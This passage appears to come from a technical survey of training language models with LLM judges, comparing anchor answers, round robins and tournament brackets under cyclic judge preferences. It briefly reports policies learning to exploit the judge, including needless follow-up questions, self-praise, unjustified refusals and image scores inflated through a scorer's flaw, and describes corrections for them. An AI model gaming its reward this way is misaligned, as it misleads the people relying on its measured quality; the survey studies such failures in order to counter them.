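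This gain is also possible without an anchor. When Huang and colleagues gave the judge a list of criteria for each prompt and had it score each rollout on its own, the averages were 40.1 and 67.1. GPT-4o also graded all the benchmarks, which may have favored a policy that had learned to beat GPT-4o's answers.

### Graded verdicts and the Beam model

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a large system with one fixed anchor per prompt. Several models wrote candidate anchors. For each prompt, the developers went through the candidates in a fixed order of priority and kept the first that passed checks for factual errors and out-of-date claims. They dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which every candidate failed.

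The judge compares a rollout with the anchor on nine criteria, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. It returns one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavored to strongly favored, which the trainer maps onto a scale from 0 to 1. The presentation order stays fixed for each prompt to deal with position bias. With five levels, a rollout that beats the anchor easily can receive a higher reward than one that barely beats it. The developers also tried scoring each rollout alone, but the scores within a group covered only about a quarter of the scale.

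Using five levels didn't keep rewards from saturating. Rewards were close to the maximum from the start when weak models wrote the anchors, and reached that level by the end of training when mid-sized models wrote them. The developers therefore set the task's difficulty by choosing which model wrote the anchors.

Only the third of three training recipes worked. In the first, the policy's rating on an internal benchmark peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge. The second used a stronger judge and stronger anchors, but the rating levelled off early. The third also corrected ways of gaming the reward, by subtracting a penalty for length and lowering the reward for needless follow-up questions, self-praise and unjustified refusals. With these corrections, the rating rose throughout training. Because the second recipe changed the judge and the anchors together,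 comparing it with the first can't show how much the stronger anchors helped.

To detect such failures, the developers rated checkpoints against six other models, from weak to strong, and collected new human judgments every two weeks rather than relying on the training reward. The benchmark predicted that the final model would beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%.

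In the human ratings, a single quality factor correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, which suggests that one score per answer describes these raters' preferences fairly well. If so, a single anchor is unlikely to distort the ranking much. But the factor's composition changed during development, with coverage mattering most for early checkpoints and focus gaining weight as the answers improved. Preferences among answers to particular prompts could also be cyclic despite the high average correlation.

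### Several answers from a frozen policy

A trainer can replace the single reference with a sample of answers from a frozen model, called the reference policy. Wang and colleagues named this anchor-guided ranking in *RRC*. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the reference policy writes n anchors for each prompt.
2. At each training step, the current policy writes a group of m rollouts.
3. The judge compares every rollout with every anchor, in a random presentation order. It can repeat each comparison and take a majority vote.
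4. A rollout's reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors it beats.

The factor of 0.1 cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, unless rollouts in the group also differ in a separate bonus for correct formatting. In the main experiments, m and n are both 8, so the reward has nine possible values, from 0 to 0.8.

The baseline is the token-probability reward with a greedy anchor. When the judge reasons before its verdict, this reward tends to collapse toward 0 or 1, so it shows little more than whether an answer beat that one anchor. In a related judge that rates single answers, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

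Anchor-guided ranking compares every rollout with every anchor, which takes m × n comparisons. Wang and colleagues present it as requiring less computation than comparing all pairs of rollouts. This is true for large groups, since 64 rollouts and eight anchors need 512 comparisons instead of 2,016. But the main experiments use eight rollouts and eight anchors, which need 64 comparisons instead of 28. With eight rollouts, the method saves comparisons only if there are three anchors or fewer. The reported training time is still shorter with anchors, at 10.6 hours compared with 13.2 for all pairs.

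Wang and colleagues found that using 8 or 16 anchors improved results substantially, but using 256 gave no further improvement or made results slightly worse. They suspect that so many answers from one model repeat one another. Sampling error would also lead to diminishing returns. For a rollout that wins half its comparisons, the standard deviation of its measured win rate is about 0.18 with 8 anchors, 0.13 with 16 and 0.03 with 256.

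### The argument for freezing the anchors

Wang and colleagues argue that anchors from a frozen policy make training more stable. If the current policy writes the anchors, each update changes both the rollouts and the answers they have to beat. The average reward is then

J = Σ π(y) × π(a) × P(y beats a), summed over all rollouts y and anchors a

and its gradient has two terms, one for the change in the rollouts and one for the change in the anchors. With frozen anchors the second term disappears, and training maximizes a function that stays the same.

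The decomposition is correct, but it doesn't show that anchors from the current policy are just a noisier version of frozen ones. A policy beats itself half the time on average, so J is 0.5 for every policy and the two terms cancel. The policy changes during training only because the algorithm treats the anchors as constants and ignores the second term. The algorithm therefore has no fixed function to maximize, and its behavior depends on the judge.

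If one score per answer explains the verdicts, current and frozen anchors rank all answers identically. Rewards fall as the current anchors improve, but they fall for the whole group, and GRPO removes most of that shift by subtracting the group's mean. With cyclic preferences, frozen anchors give training a stable target, which is the answer that beats the reference policy most often, even if other answers easily beat that answer.

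Wang and colleagues also tested a method that compares the rollouts with one another, which gives each rollout seven opponents from the current policy instead of eight frozen ones. Without voting, frozen anchors did better in 16 of 20 comparisons, covering two sizes of judge, policies with and without reasoning, and five benchmarks. The average lead was 0.8 points. With the smaller judge, frozen anchors were slightly behind on AlpacaEval 2. These results support freezing only weakly, because the 20 comparisons come from four pairs of training runs.

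### How much of the gain comes from the anchors

With the larger judge, anchor-guided ranking raised the win rate from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. The judge reasoned before giving its verdict in the AlpacaEval 2 baseline but gave it immediately in the Arena-Hard v2 baseline. The final figures also include eight votes per comparison. With a single verdict, anchor-guided ranking reached 39.4% and 11.0%, so voting added 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 on Arena-Hard v2.

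The remaining gain combines several changes. The number of opponents rose from one to eight, a frozen policy replaced the current one as their source, and the reward became a count of wins instead of a token probability. An experiment with the smaller judge separates some of these. Except for the first row, all the methods made the same number of judge calls:

| Opponents | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
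|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Token probability | 31.4 | 50.2 |
| Greedy answer | Majority of repeated verdicts | 32.8 | 52.1 |
| Greedy answer | Average of repeated probabilities | 30.1 | 51.4 |
| Other rollouts | Number of wins | 36.4 | 55.6 |
| Frozen anchors | Number of wins | 35.8 | 56.8 |

Extra calls against the same greedy answer added at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Counting wins over several opponents added another 3.0 to 3.6 points, whether the opponents were frozen or came from the current policy. So most of the gain seems to come from counting wins over several opponents, and little from freezing them.

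The table can't separate the effects of the number of opponents and the reward format, because a majority vote against one answer gives only two possible rewards, while a count over eight answers gives nine. A run that averaged the judge's probabilities over the same eight anchors would separate them. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 also compare every policy with a single older GPT-4 model, so gains on these benchmarks don't guarantee gains against other opponents.

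### References that span a range of quality

Answers from one frozen policy are usually of similar quality, so a policy that improves a lot will start to beat most of them at about the same time. *Tournament Style RL*, an ICML 2026 paper, instead collects a small set of references of varying quality and ranks them before training. Each rollout is compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so a single mistake by the judge changes the reward only slightly.

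The method outperformed existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and in blind comparisons people also preferred its answers. The share of wins doesn't depend on how the references rank, so the ranking is presumably meant to make sure they cover the range.

The Bradley-Terry model shows what a range of references buys. The table gives the difference in expected reward between two rollouts whose scores are one point apart:

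| Rollouts' scores | One anchor at 0 | Anchors at 0, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.231 | 0.137 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.072 | 0.151 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.011 | 0.105 |

The single anchor is better at first, and it needs a third of the calls. By the time the rollouts have scores of 4 and 5, the single anchor barely distinguishes them, while the set still does. A range of references is worth the extra calls if the trainer expects the policy to improve a lot. For a short run that starts from a good model, references near the policy's level are more efficient.

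Using a set of answers of mixed quality also changes what the reward measures. *RankBuffer* (2026) reimplemented anchor-guided ranking with seven existing answers per prompt from the dataset Nectar, because *RRC* names no public checkpoint as its reference policy. The judge didn't see how Nectar ranks these answers. This version's reward estimates the win rate against seven particular answers of different quality, whereas the original method estimates it against one frozen policy. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, the two versions could train the policy towards different answers.

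### What benchmark anchors suggest about strength

The most detailed evidence on the strength of anchors comes from research on ranking language models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of 750 prompts. It compared the resulting rankings with one based on all pairs of models, which took more than 850,000 comparisons with five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation with the all-pairs ranking was 0.957 for the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.818 for the worst, o3.

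The strongest and weakest models made the poorest anchors, and o3 was the strongest of the 22. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not be used to rank the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison informative if two models get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, 45% of comparisons were informative, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure.

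A benchmark with low informativeness needs many more prompts. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, detecting this difference reliably takes 617 such prompts. To get that many with o3 as the anchor, the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts in total, almost twice as many as it has.

An anchor used in training should also win some comparisons and lose others, so its quality should be average relative to the policy's rollouts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best anchor is stronger when all the models under comparison are strong, and training keeps shifting the range of quality being compared. Rollouts from one policy are also closer in quality than the outputs of 22 different models, so the range of suitable anchors is probably narrower.

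The benchmark correlations don't carry over to GRPO. A benchmark averages results over hundreds of prompts before ranking models, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues rely on this averaging to cancel most cycles on individual prompts. GRPO calculates advantages separately for each prompt, so a cycle affects the update directly. An anchor that works well for a benchmark may also be far too strong or too weak on a particular prompt.

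The trainer can adapt their inexpensive pilot test, in which ten prompts and a few models were enough to identify the worst anchors. Before training, the judge compares a few groups of rollouts with each candidate anchor, and the trainer counts how often two rollouts get different verdicts. Repeating the count during training shows when the anchor no longer separates the policy's rollouts. The count can't detect a cycle in the judge's preferences, because the wrong rollout can get the better verdict even when the anchor separates the two.

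### Anchor sets as weights on opponents

In the running example, A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the trainer uses A as the fixed anchor and the policy starts by answering B almost every time. The reward is 0.1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0.7 for C, so training moves the policy to C. The average reward rises from about 0.1 to 0.7, even though the same judge prefers the policy's original answer to its new one in 60% of comparisons.

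Adding anchors doesn't remove the dependence on the trainer's choice. If a, b and c are the shares of A, B and C among the anchors, the average rewards are:

- A: 0.5a + 0.9b + 0.3c
- B: 0.1a + 0.5b + 0.6c
- C: 0.7a + 0.4b + 0.5c

These are win rates against an opponent who gives the three answers with probabilities a, b and c. Choosing a set of anchors therefore amounts to choosing how much each opponent counts:

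| Anchors | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.700 | C |
| A, B, C | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.533 | A |
| A, A, B, C | 0.550 | 0.325 | 0.575 | C |
| One A, two B, five C | 0.475 | 0.513 | 0.500 | B |
| One A, two B, four C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | None |

The favored answer changes exactly at the Nash weights, which are 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. A gets the highest reward if B makes up more than 2/7 of the anchors and C less than 4/7. B gets the highest reward if C makes up more than 4/7 and A less than 1/7. C gets the highest reward if A makes up more than 1/7 and B less than 2/7.

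With the Nash weights, every answer and every policy has a reward of 0.5, so the anchors don't change the policy, even if it always answers B and loses to A 90% of the time. No fixed set of anchors can therefore train a policy to give this Nash mixture. Any other weights push the policy towards a single answer, or towards two answers that tie for the highest reward. A penalty for leaving the reference model may stop the policy earlier, at a mixture that depends on the reference model and the strength of the penalty.

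When a frozen policy generates the anchors, chance also affects the weights. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, so A has the highest true win rate against it. If the trainer draws eight anchors, A gets the highest average reward in 52% of draws, C in 43% and B in 5%. Even with 256 anchors, C comes first in about 6% of draws. The trainer stores the anchors, so the error for that prompt stays the same at every step. Drawing new anchors from the same frozen policy at each step would let these errors average out, but would require generating more answers.

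Majority voting changes the rewards again, because it discards the margins. With enough votes, A, B and C all get the same reward against an equal mixture of anchors, whereas averaging the votes would keep A ahead.

Replacing an outgrown anchor with the policy's latest answer solves the saturation problem, but it can send the policy around the preference cycle, as a greedy anchor can. Keeping some old anchors when adding new ones makes this less likely, but the trainer still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

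Fixed anchors are a good choice if the trainer can justify these weights, for instance because the model will compete with known rivals in known proportions. They are also reasonable if the judge passed the test for cycles and strong stochastic transitivity, since the weights then hardly affect the ranking and the trainer can choose anchors based only on their strength.

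## Comparing rollouts with each other: round robins and tournaments

The rollouts in a group can also serve as anchors for one another, so the trainer needs no greedy answer or stored references, and the opponents improve as the policy does. Comparing every pair requires many calls to the judge, so some developers run tournaments that skip most of the pairs. Skipping pairs mainly adds noise if the judge's verdicts fit a single ranking, but if the verdicts contain a cycle, the order of the matches can determine which answer training favors.

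### Comparing every pair

In a round robin, the judge compares each of the N rollouts with all the others. The reward is the win rate within the group:

reward of i = (wins of i against the other rollouts) / (N − 1)

A round robin of N rollouts takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for a group of eight, 120 for 16 and 496 for 32. In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) judge each pair in both orders and average the results, so each rollout gets half a win when the two verdicts conflict. The self-competitive ranking in *RRC* also counts wins over the other rollouts.

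In a round robin where ties count as half a win, the rewards in every group average exactly 0.5, so the lopsided groups that a strong or weak random anchor produces can't occur. Each comparison also counts toward the rewards of both rollouts. In a group of eight, each rollout has seven opponents instead of one.

The result still depends on which answers the trainer happened to sample. Here are two groups of four from the running example, in which A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6 and C beats A with probability 0.7:

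| Group | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| A, B, C, C | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.00 | −1.63 | +0.82 |

Replacing one copy of B with a copy of C swaps one of A's easy wins for a likely loss. The update goes from strongly reinforcing A to not reinforcing it, and C now scores highest.

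A round robin ranks each answer by its win rate against the mix of answers in the group, so the thresholds for anchor sets apply here too. If a policy gives the three answers equally often and the trainer samples groups of eight, A leads in 50% of groups, C in 42% and B in 7%, even if the judge returns exact probabilities.

Unlike an unlucky set of stored anchors, an unlucky group affects only one step, so the distortions cancel out over many groups. A rollout's average reward is its win rate against the current policy, as with a random anchor, so the round robin has the same objective as Borda, with the policy itself as the opponent. Dr. GRPO, which Sutawika and colleagues use, preserves this average because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

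How much time the extra comparisons add depends on the task. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with round robins and timed the reward calculation. With eight images per group, it took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for absolute scores. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds, compared with 5. Because the comparisons ran in parallel, the time rose much less than the number of comparisons.

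The difference was much larger for long research reports. Yang and colleagues needed 88.6 hours for one pass through the data with a round robin, but 11.5 hours on average with absolute scores. The number of comparisons can't explain most of this gap, since a single knockout bracket took 59.7 hours with just 7 judge calls per group, and each further bracket added three to five hours. The rest may be because the judge has to read two long reports at a time or because the policies came to write longer ones.

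### Cheaper formats

Zhang and colleagues tested four formats that need fewer comparisons. The simplest is comparison with the greedy answer alone. The one they prefer, seeded single elimination, uses those comparisons to arrange a knockout bracket:

1. The policy writes one greedy answer and N−1 sampled rollouts, which together form the group.
2. The judge compares each sampled rollout with the greedy answer and scores both. The greedy answer's own score is its average over these comparisons. The trainer sorts the group by score to get the seeds.
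3. The top seed plays the bottom seed, the second seed plays the second from the bottom, and so on. The winner of each match advances and the loser is out.
4. The rollouts rank by how far they got. Those that went out in the same round rank by their average scores in earlier matches.

Steps 2 and 3 take N−1 comparisons each. The seeds are meant to keep the best rollouts apart until late in the tournament. In a random bracket of eight, the two best meet in the first round one time in seven. When they do, the second best finishes in the bottom half, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

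In double elimination, a rollout that loses once drops into a losers' bracket, and a second loss eliminates it. Every rollout except the winner loses twice, so ranking N rollouts takes 2N−2 comparisons, or one more if the winner also lost once. Zhang and colleagues pair the rollouts at random in the first round, because seeding would require more comparisons than seeded single elimination does.

A Swiss tournament eliminates no rollouts. Each round pairs rollouts that have the same record. After three rounds in a group of eight, one rollout has three wins, three have two, three have one and one has none. Rollouts with equal wins are ranked by their Buchholz score, the sum of their opponents' wins.

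Yang and colleagues use repeated random brackets instead of seeds. Their method, Tournament-GRPO, works as follows:

1. The trainer shuffles the rollouts and divides them into pairs.
2. The judge picks the winner of each pair. The winner gets one point and advances.
3. The trainer shuffles the remaining rollouts and repeats step 2 until one is left.
4. The trainer runs the whole bracket M times and adds up the points.
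5. The trainer rescales the totals so that the best rollout gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and adds 1 for the correct format.

In a second version, the judge sees four rollouts at a time and picks two. A group of eight then needs only three judge calls per bracket, though the judge reads four rollouts in each call.

The number of comparisons for each format is:

| Format | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
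|---|---|---|
| Greedy anchor | 7 | 15 |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 32 |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 30 or 31 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 |
| Three random brackets of pairs | 21 | 45 |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 |

For a group of eight rollouts, the saving over a round robin is modest. Four random brackets require as many comparisons as a round robin, and eight require twice as many. The formats that use fewer comparisons become attractive at 16 rollouts or more.

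### What a bracket does with a cycle

A bracket for three rollouts gives one of them a bye, which is a free pass to the final. Take the running example and suppose that the judge always follows its majorities:

- If A gets the bye, B beats C and then loses to A.
- If B gets the bye, C beats A and then loses to B.
- If C gets the bye, A beats B and then loses to C.

Whoever gets the bye wins, because the first match eliminates the only answer that could have beaten it. The judge's random variation weakens this effect but doesn't remove it:

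| Answer with the bye | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 6% | 28% |
| B | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| C | 27% | 6% | 67% |
| Drawn at random | 40% | 19% | 41% |

Groups of 4, 8 or 16 need no byes, but a weak rollout can have the same effect. Suppose a fourth answer, D, loses to all the others. Whichever answer meets D in the first round is sure to advance, so the percentages above apply again.

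In seeded single elimination, the top seed gets this free pass. Suppose A is the greedy answer and the answers are seeded by how they compare with it. C is seeded first because it beats A, followed by A, B and D. C then plays D while A plays B, and C usually beats A in the final. If B is the greedy answer, the seeds are A, B, C and D, in that order, and A usually wins. If C is the greedy answer, B is seeded first and is the most likely winner.

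These are the same three answers that each anchor favored when the trainer used it alone. The knockout stage adds a second set of comparisons, but in a cycle it tends to confirm the seeding. The format therefore gives little protection against the bias of a single anchor.

Random brackets vary which answer gets the free pass, so averaging over many of them removes the effect of the draw. With A, B, C and D in the group, A averages 1.13 points per bracket, C 1.11 and B 0.76. A round robin also puts A first, with rewards of 0.73 for A, 0.70 for C and 0.57 for B. But the two formats measure different things, because a round robin treats all opponents equally, while a bracket also rewards beating answers that have already beaten others.

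The points system can therefore change the winner. Yang and colleagues give one point for every win and mention that later rounds could count for more. In this example, C wins slightly more tournaments than A, so it would overtake A if a win in the final were worth more than 3⅓ points.

### Cycles that do no harm

A judge can still separate good answers from bad ones despite some cycles in its preferences. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove a lemma about this case in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. They study how to pick one answer from several written by a fixed model, but the argument also applies to round-robin rewards.

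Suppose every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and the judge always prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one. Its preferences within each class can be random or cyclic. If a group contains at least one acceptable answer, the answer with the most wins is acceptable.

The proof is by counting. Let U be the number of unacceptable answers. Each acceptable answer beats all of them, so it has at least U wins. An unacceptable answer loses to every acceptable one, so it can beat at most the other U−1 unacceptable answers. In a group with three acceptable and five unacceptable answers, every acceptable answer wins at least five comparisons and no unacceptable answer wins more than four.

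The count proves that every acceptable rollout gets a higher reward than every unacceptable one, which is a stronger result than the lemma. If A, B and C are all acceptable, their cycle affects only how they rank among themselves. This could be harmless if the three answers differ only in style.

A knockout bracket offers a weaker guarantee. Its winner is also acceptable, since only another acceptable rollout can eliminate an acceptable one. But if two acceptable rollouts meet in the first round, the loser finishes in the bottom half, possibly behind unacceptable rollouts that had easier opponents. This matters little for choosing one answer, but it matters for GRPO because GRPO trains on every rollout in the group.

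Even a round robin can penalize acceptable answers. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are acceptable and the judge ranks them in a clear order. They win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 comparisons, and the eighth wins none. The average is 3.5, so the three acceptable rollouts with the fewest wins get negative advantages, and GRPO makes them less probable.

The assumption about the judge is also strict, because the gap between the two classes can be as small as one win. If a group has only one acceptable answer, a single mistake can put an unacceptable answer first. Hanneke and colleagues calculate how accurate a learned judge must be to guarantee a good choice. If the policy writes an acceptable answer 30% of the time and the trainer wants to pick one in 90% of cases, their bound requires ten candidates and a judge that misranks an acceptable and an unacceptable answer in only about 0.1% of randomly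 drawn pairs. The bound is cautious, since it counts any such mistake as a failure, but no judge covered so far is close to that accurate.

### Turning places into rewards

Zhang and colleagues convert the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, whatever the format. With places numbered from 0 for the best to N−1 for the worst,

reward = 1 − place / (N − 1)

Every group of eight then produces the same advantages, from +1.53 for first place through +1.09, +0.65 and +0.22 down to −1.53 for last. This prevents one extreme score from dominating the update, but it discards the margins between scores.

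Suppose one rollout is excellent and the other seven are equally mediocre. With exact win probabilities, a round robin gives the excellent rollout a reward of 1 and each of the others 3/7. The advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, so the update mostly reinforces the excellent rollout. If the rollouts are instead ranked and given evenly spaced rewards, the excellent rollout's advantage is only +1.53, and the advantages of the mediocre ones range from +1.09 to −1.53 although they are equally good.

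Ranking rollouts by place also hides cycles. If every comparison has a winner and a group contains a cycle, at least two rollouts have the same number of wins. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win, and a reward based on win rates gives all three an advantage of zero. Converting places into rewards requires a strict order, which turns this tie into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. In a bracket, the rollout with the bye gets the +1.22.

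Yang and colleagues keep the points from their brackets instead of converting them into places. After one bracket of eight, the totals are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If all the rollouts have the correct format, GRPO gives the winner an advantage of +2.02 and each first-round loser −0.83. A single bracket strongly reinforces the winner but gives all four first-round losers the same advantage, and repeated brackets gradually separate them.

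### How the formats compared in travel planning

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on travel-planning tasks with each format, using groups of eight. The scores are win rates against plans by stronger commercial models:

| Format | Comparisons | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Greedy anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
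| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination scored within 0.4 points of the round robin with half as many comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it ranks the rollouts almost as accurately. But the benchmark has five tasks with 50 requests each, and one task accounts for nearly all the differences between methods. On that task, searching for nearby places, seeded single elimination scored 69.9%, the round robin 66.3%, Swiss rounds 43.0% and the greedy anchor 41.3%. On the other four tasks, seeded single elimination averaged 23.2%, the round robin 24.5%, Swiss rounds 24.6% and the greedy anchor 24.4%.

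The formats may therefore differ on one kind of task and hardly at all on the others. Two of the training runs may also have learned the search task better by chance. One result per format isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The evidence is better for using the saved comparisons on larger groups. With seeded single elimination, the average win rate rose from 20.8% with two rollouts per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. A group of 16 needs 30 comparisons in this format, about as many as a round robin of eight, which scored 32.9%. Most of the improvement from 8 to 16 came from tasks other than the place search, such as one-day trip planning, which rose from 34.9% to 58.0%. The larger group also doubles the answers the policy has to write, which can take more resources than the judging when each answer requires many searches.

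Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO on absolute scores, and GRPO stayed at 16.4%. The 25-point gap overstates the benefit of comparing rollouts because the judge for the absolute scores read only the final answers, while the tournament judge also saw the reasoning and tool calls. The evaluators graded the reasoning as well.

One of the two evaluators, Qwen3-Max, was also the training judge. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time. This makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from fitting one judge's preferences, but the agreement is too low to distinguish formats that differ by only a point or two.

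### Repeated brackets in research reports

Yang and colleagues compared random brackets with a round robin on research reports, using groups of eight. They varied the number of brackets and whether the judge saw two or four reports at a time. The table gives the scores after one and two passes through the training data:

| Brackets | Pairs: judge calls | First pass | Second pass | Fours: judge calls | First pass | Second pass |
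|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The best tournament scores, 52.28 and 55.09, are 6.03 and 4.52 points above the round robin's 46.25 and 50.57.

However, these are different tournaments. Three brackets of pairs scored best after the first pass but fell to 47.81 after the second, below the round robin. Eight brackets of fours scored worst after the first pass and best after the second. If repeating brackets only reduced noise, scores should rise with the number of brackets and then level off. Yang and colleagues suggest that sharp comparisons between two reports help early in training, when quality varies widely, and that larger sets help later. Their suggestion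 doesn't explain why three brackets did so much worse than two or four in three of the four columns.

Chance is a simpler explanation. Each setting had only one training run, and the ten tournament scores have a standard deviation of almost 4 points after the first pass and about 3 after the second. The best of ten such runs would typically beat their average by about one and a half standard deviations, or 5 to 6 points. The averages over the ten settings were 47.1 and 51.8 after the two passes, about a point above the round robin. The round robin also had just one run, so that difference is too small to establish an advantage.

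An example from Yang and colleagues' training logs also suggests that using only a few brackets gives noisy rewards. After two brackets of pairs, the highest total in one group was 3 points. Winning a bracket is worth 3 points, so the two brackets had different winners, and each winner lost its first match in the other bracket. A perfectly consistent judge would have given the best report all 6 points. This is only one group, and position bias, random errors or a cycle could each have caused the disagreement.

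Because the training judge had also graded these tests, Yang and colleagues had a different Qwen model regrade the policies from the first pass. The round robin then scored 35.50, while tournaments with one, two, three and four brackets of pairs scored 38.64, 42.02, 38.71 and 43.06. All four tournaments beat the round robin, which is the best evidence in their favor. But under the new judge, four brackets rose from almost level with the round robin to first place, and three brackets fell from first to third.

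They also repeated this grading three times, and the scores varied by only about 0.1 points. This shows that the grading is repeatable, but not whether a second training run would produce a similar policy. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, two brackets scored 52.54 and the round robin scored 51.69. The other three tournaments scored slightly less than the round robin.

A random bracket has no obvious advantage over a round robin in accuracy, since it observes fewer pairs. A bracket might still train a better policy because it rewards the winner more strongly. Testing this would require several training runs per format and a round robin whose rewards also favor the top places. The current results support brackets mainly as a way to reduce the number of judge calls.

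### Separating the reward from the judge

Switching from absolute scores to win rates usually changes the judge as well as the reward. In their work on images, Wang and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same judge. They took the scores from UnifiedReward, a model that scores one image at a time, and counted how many other images in the group each image outscored. The resulting win rates add no new information and can't produce a cycle.

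| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Absolute scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates calculated from the scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Calculating win rates from the scores added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, and 0.85 on GenEval. Using a pairwise judge added another 5.14 and 2.40 points, respectively. So most of the gain on these benchmarks came from the pairwise judge.

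Wang and colleagues put more weight on the change in the reward. With absolute scores, the images became unnaturally dark as training continued, and using win rates computed from the same scores largely prevented this. They attribute the improvement to the wider spread of the rewards, but GRPO's normalization cancels a wider spread. A more likely reason is that win rates are evenly spaced. If one image scores 3.30 and the others 3.11, 3.10 and 3.09, absolute scores give the first an advantage of +1.73, while win rates give it +1.34. An image that gets an unusually high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring model therefore receives a smaller advantage.

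They also tested the method with a less reliable judge by reversing 10% of the verdicts at random. The score on UniGenBench fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result for absolute scores. Reversing 10% of a perfectly consistent judge's verdicts would make about 9% of triples cyclic. These cycles have little lasting effect, because random reversals move every expected win rate towards 0.5 by the same proportion and leave the order the same on average. The test doesn't cover a judge whose preferences are cyclic even without random reversals.

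Gemini 2.5 Pro graded UniGenBench and, unlike the graders in the two previous studies, was a different model from the training judge. It agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 checks. Each method still has only one reported result.

### Showing the judge a reference answer

Sutawika and colleagues used round robins to teach a model to reason in 18 languages. For each problem, the policy wrote eight solutions, and GPT-4o-mini compared all 28 pairs in both orders. The reward was the win rate plus up to three points for a correct final answer, the right format and the right language. They chose win rates partly because of a theoretical guarantee for training with cyclic preferences. That guarantee applies to the policy over many updates, not to the ranking within one group.

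The judge also saw a correct solution in English, which the policy didn't see, and had to decide which of the two solutions was closer to it in meaning. Because the English solution is the standard for the comparison and doesn't compete in it, the policy can't outgrow it by learning to beat it.

For every group size tested, the judge's preferences were less cyclic with the reference than without it, though inconsistency increased with group size in both cases. The reference probably helps because closeness to one fixed text is a single quantity. A judge that measured it perfectly would produce no cycles, whereas a judge asked which solution is better may weigh different qualities in different pairs.

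The reference also made the judge more accurate in most cases:

| Comparison | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning and answer against wrong reasoning and answer | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Correct against wrong reasoning, both with a correct answer | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct against wrong reasoning, both with a wrong answer | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The last row matters most early in training, when the policy rarely reaches a correct answer and the judge has to reward partial progress. Without the reference, the judge did slightly worse than chance.

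The effect on the trained policy was smaller. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 63.5% without the reference and 64.6% with it. The largest gain was on translated mathematics problems, from 53.6% to 56.8%, while accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 53.7%. Because the reference changed both the judge's accuracy and its consistency, the experiment can't show how much the reduction in cycles contributed to the average gain.

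These benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the policy couldn't score well by learning the judge's preferences. Adding the judge's win rate to the three checkable rewards raised overall accuracy from 57.8% to 61.9%. All of the gain came from mathematics, the subject of the training problems. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on reading comprehension and by 2.4 on general knowledge.

A reference answer is therefore worth trying when a good one exists, since it reduces cycles before they reach the reward. It is less suitable for fiction or advice, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference and the judge would penalize it for that.

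## Fitting a single score and removing cycles

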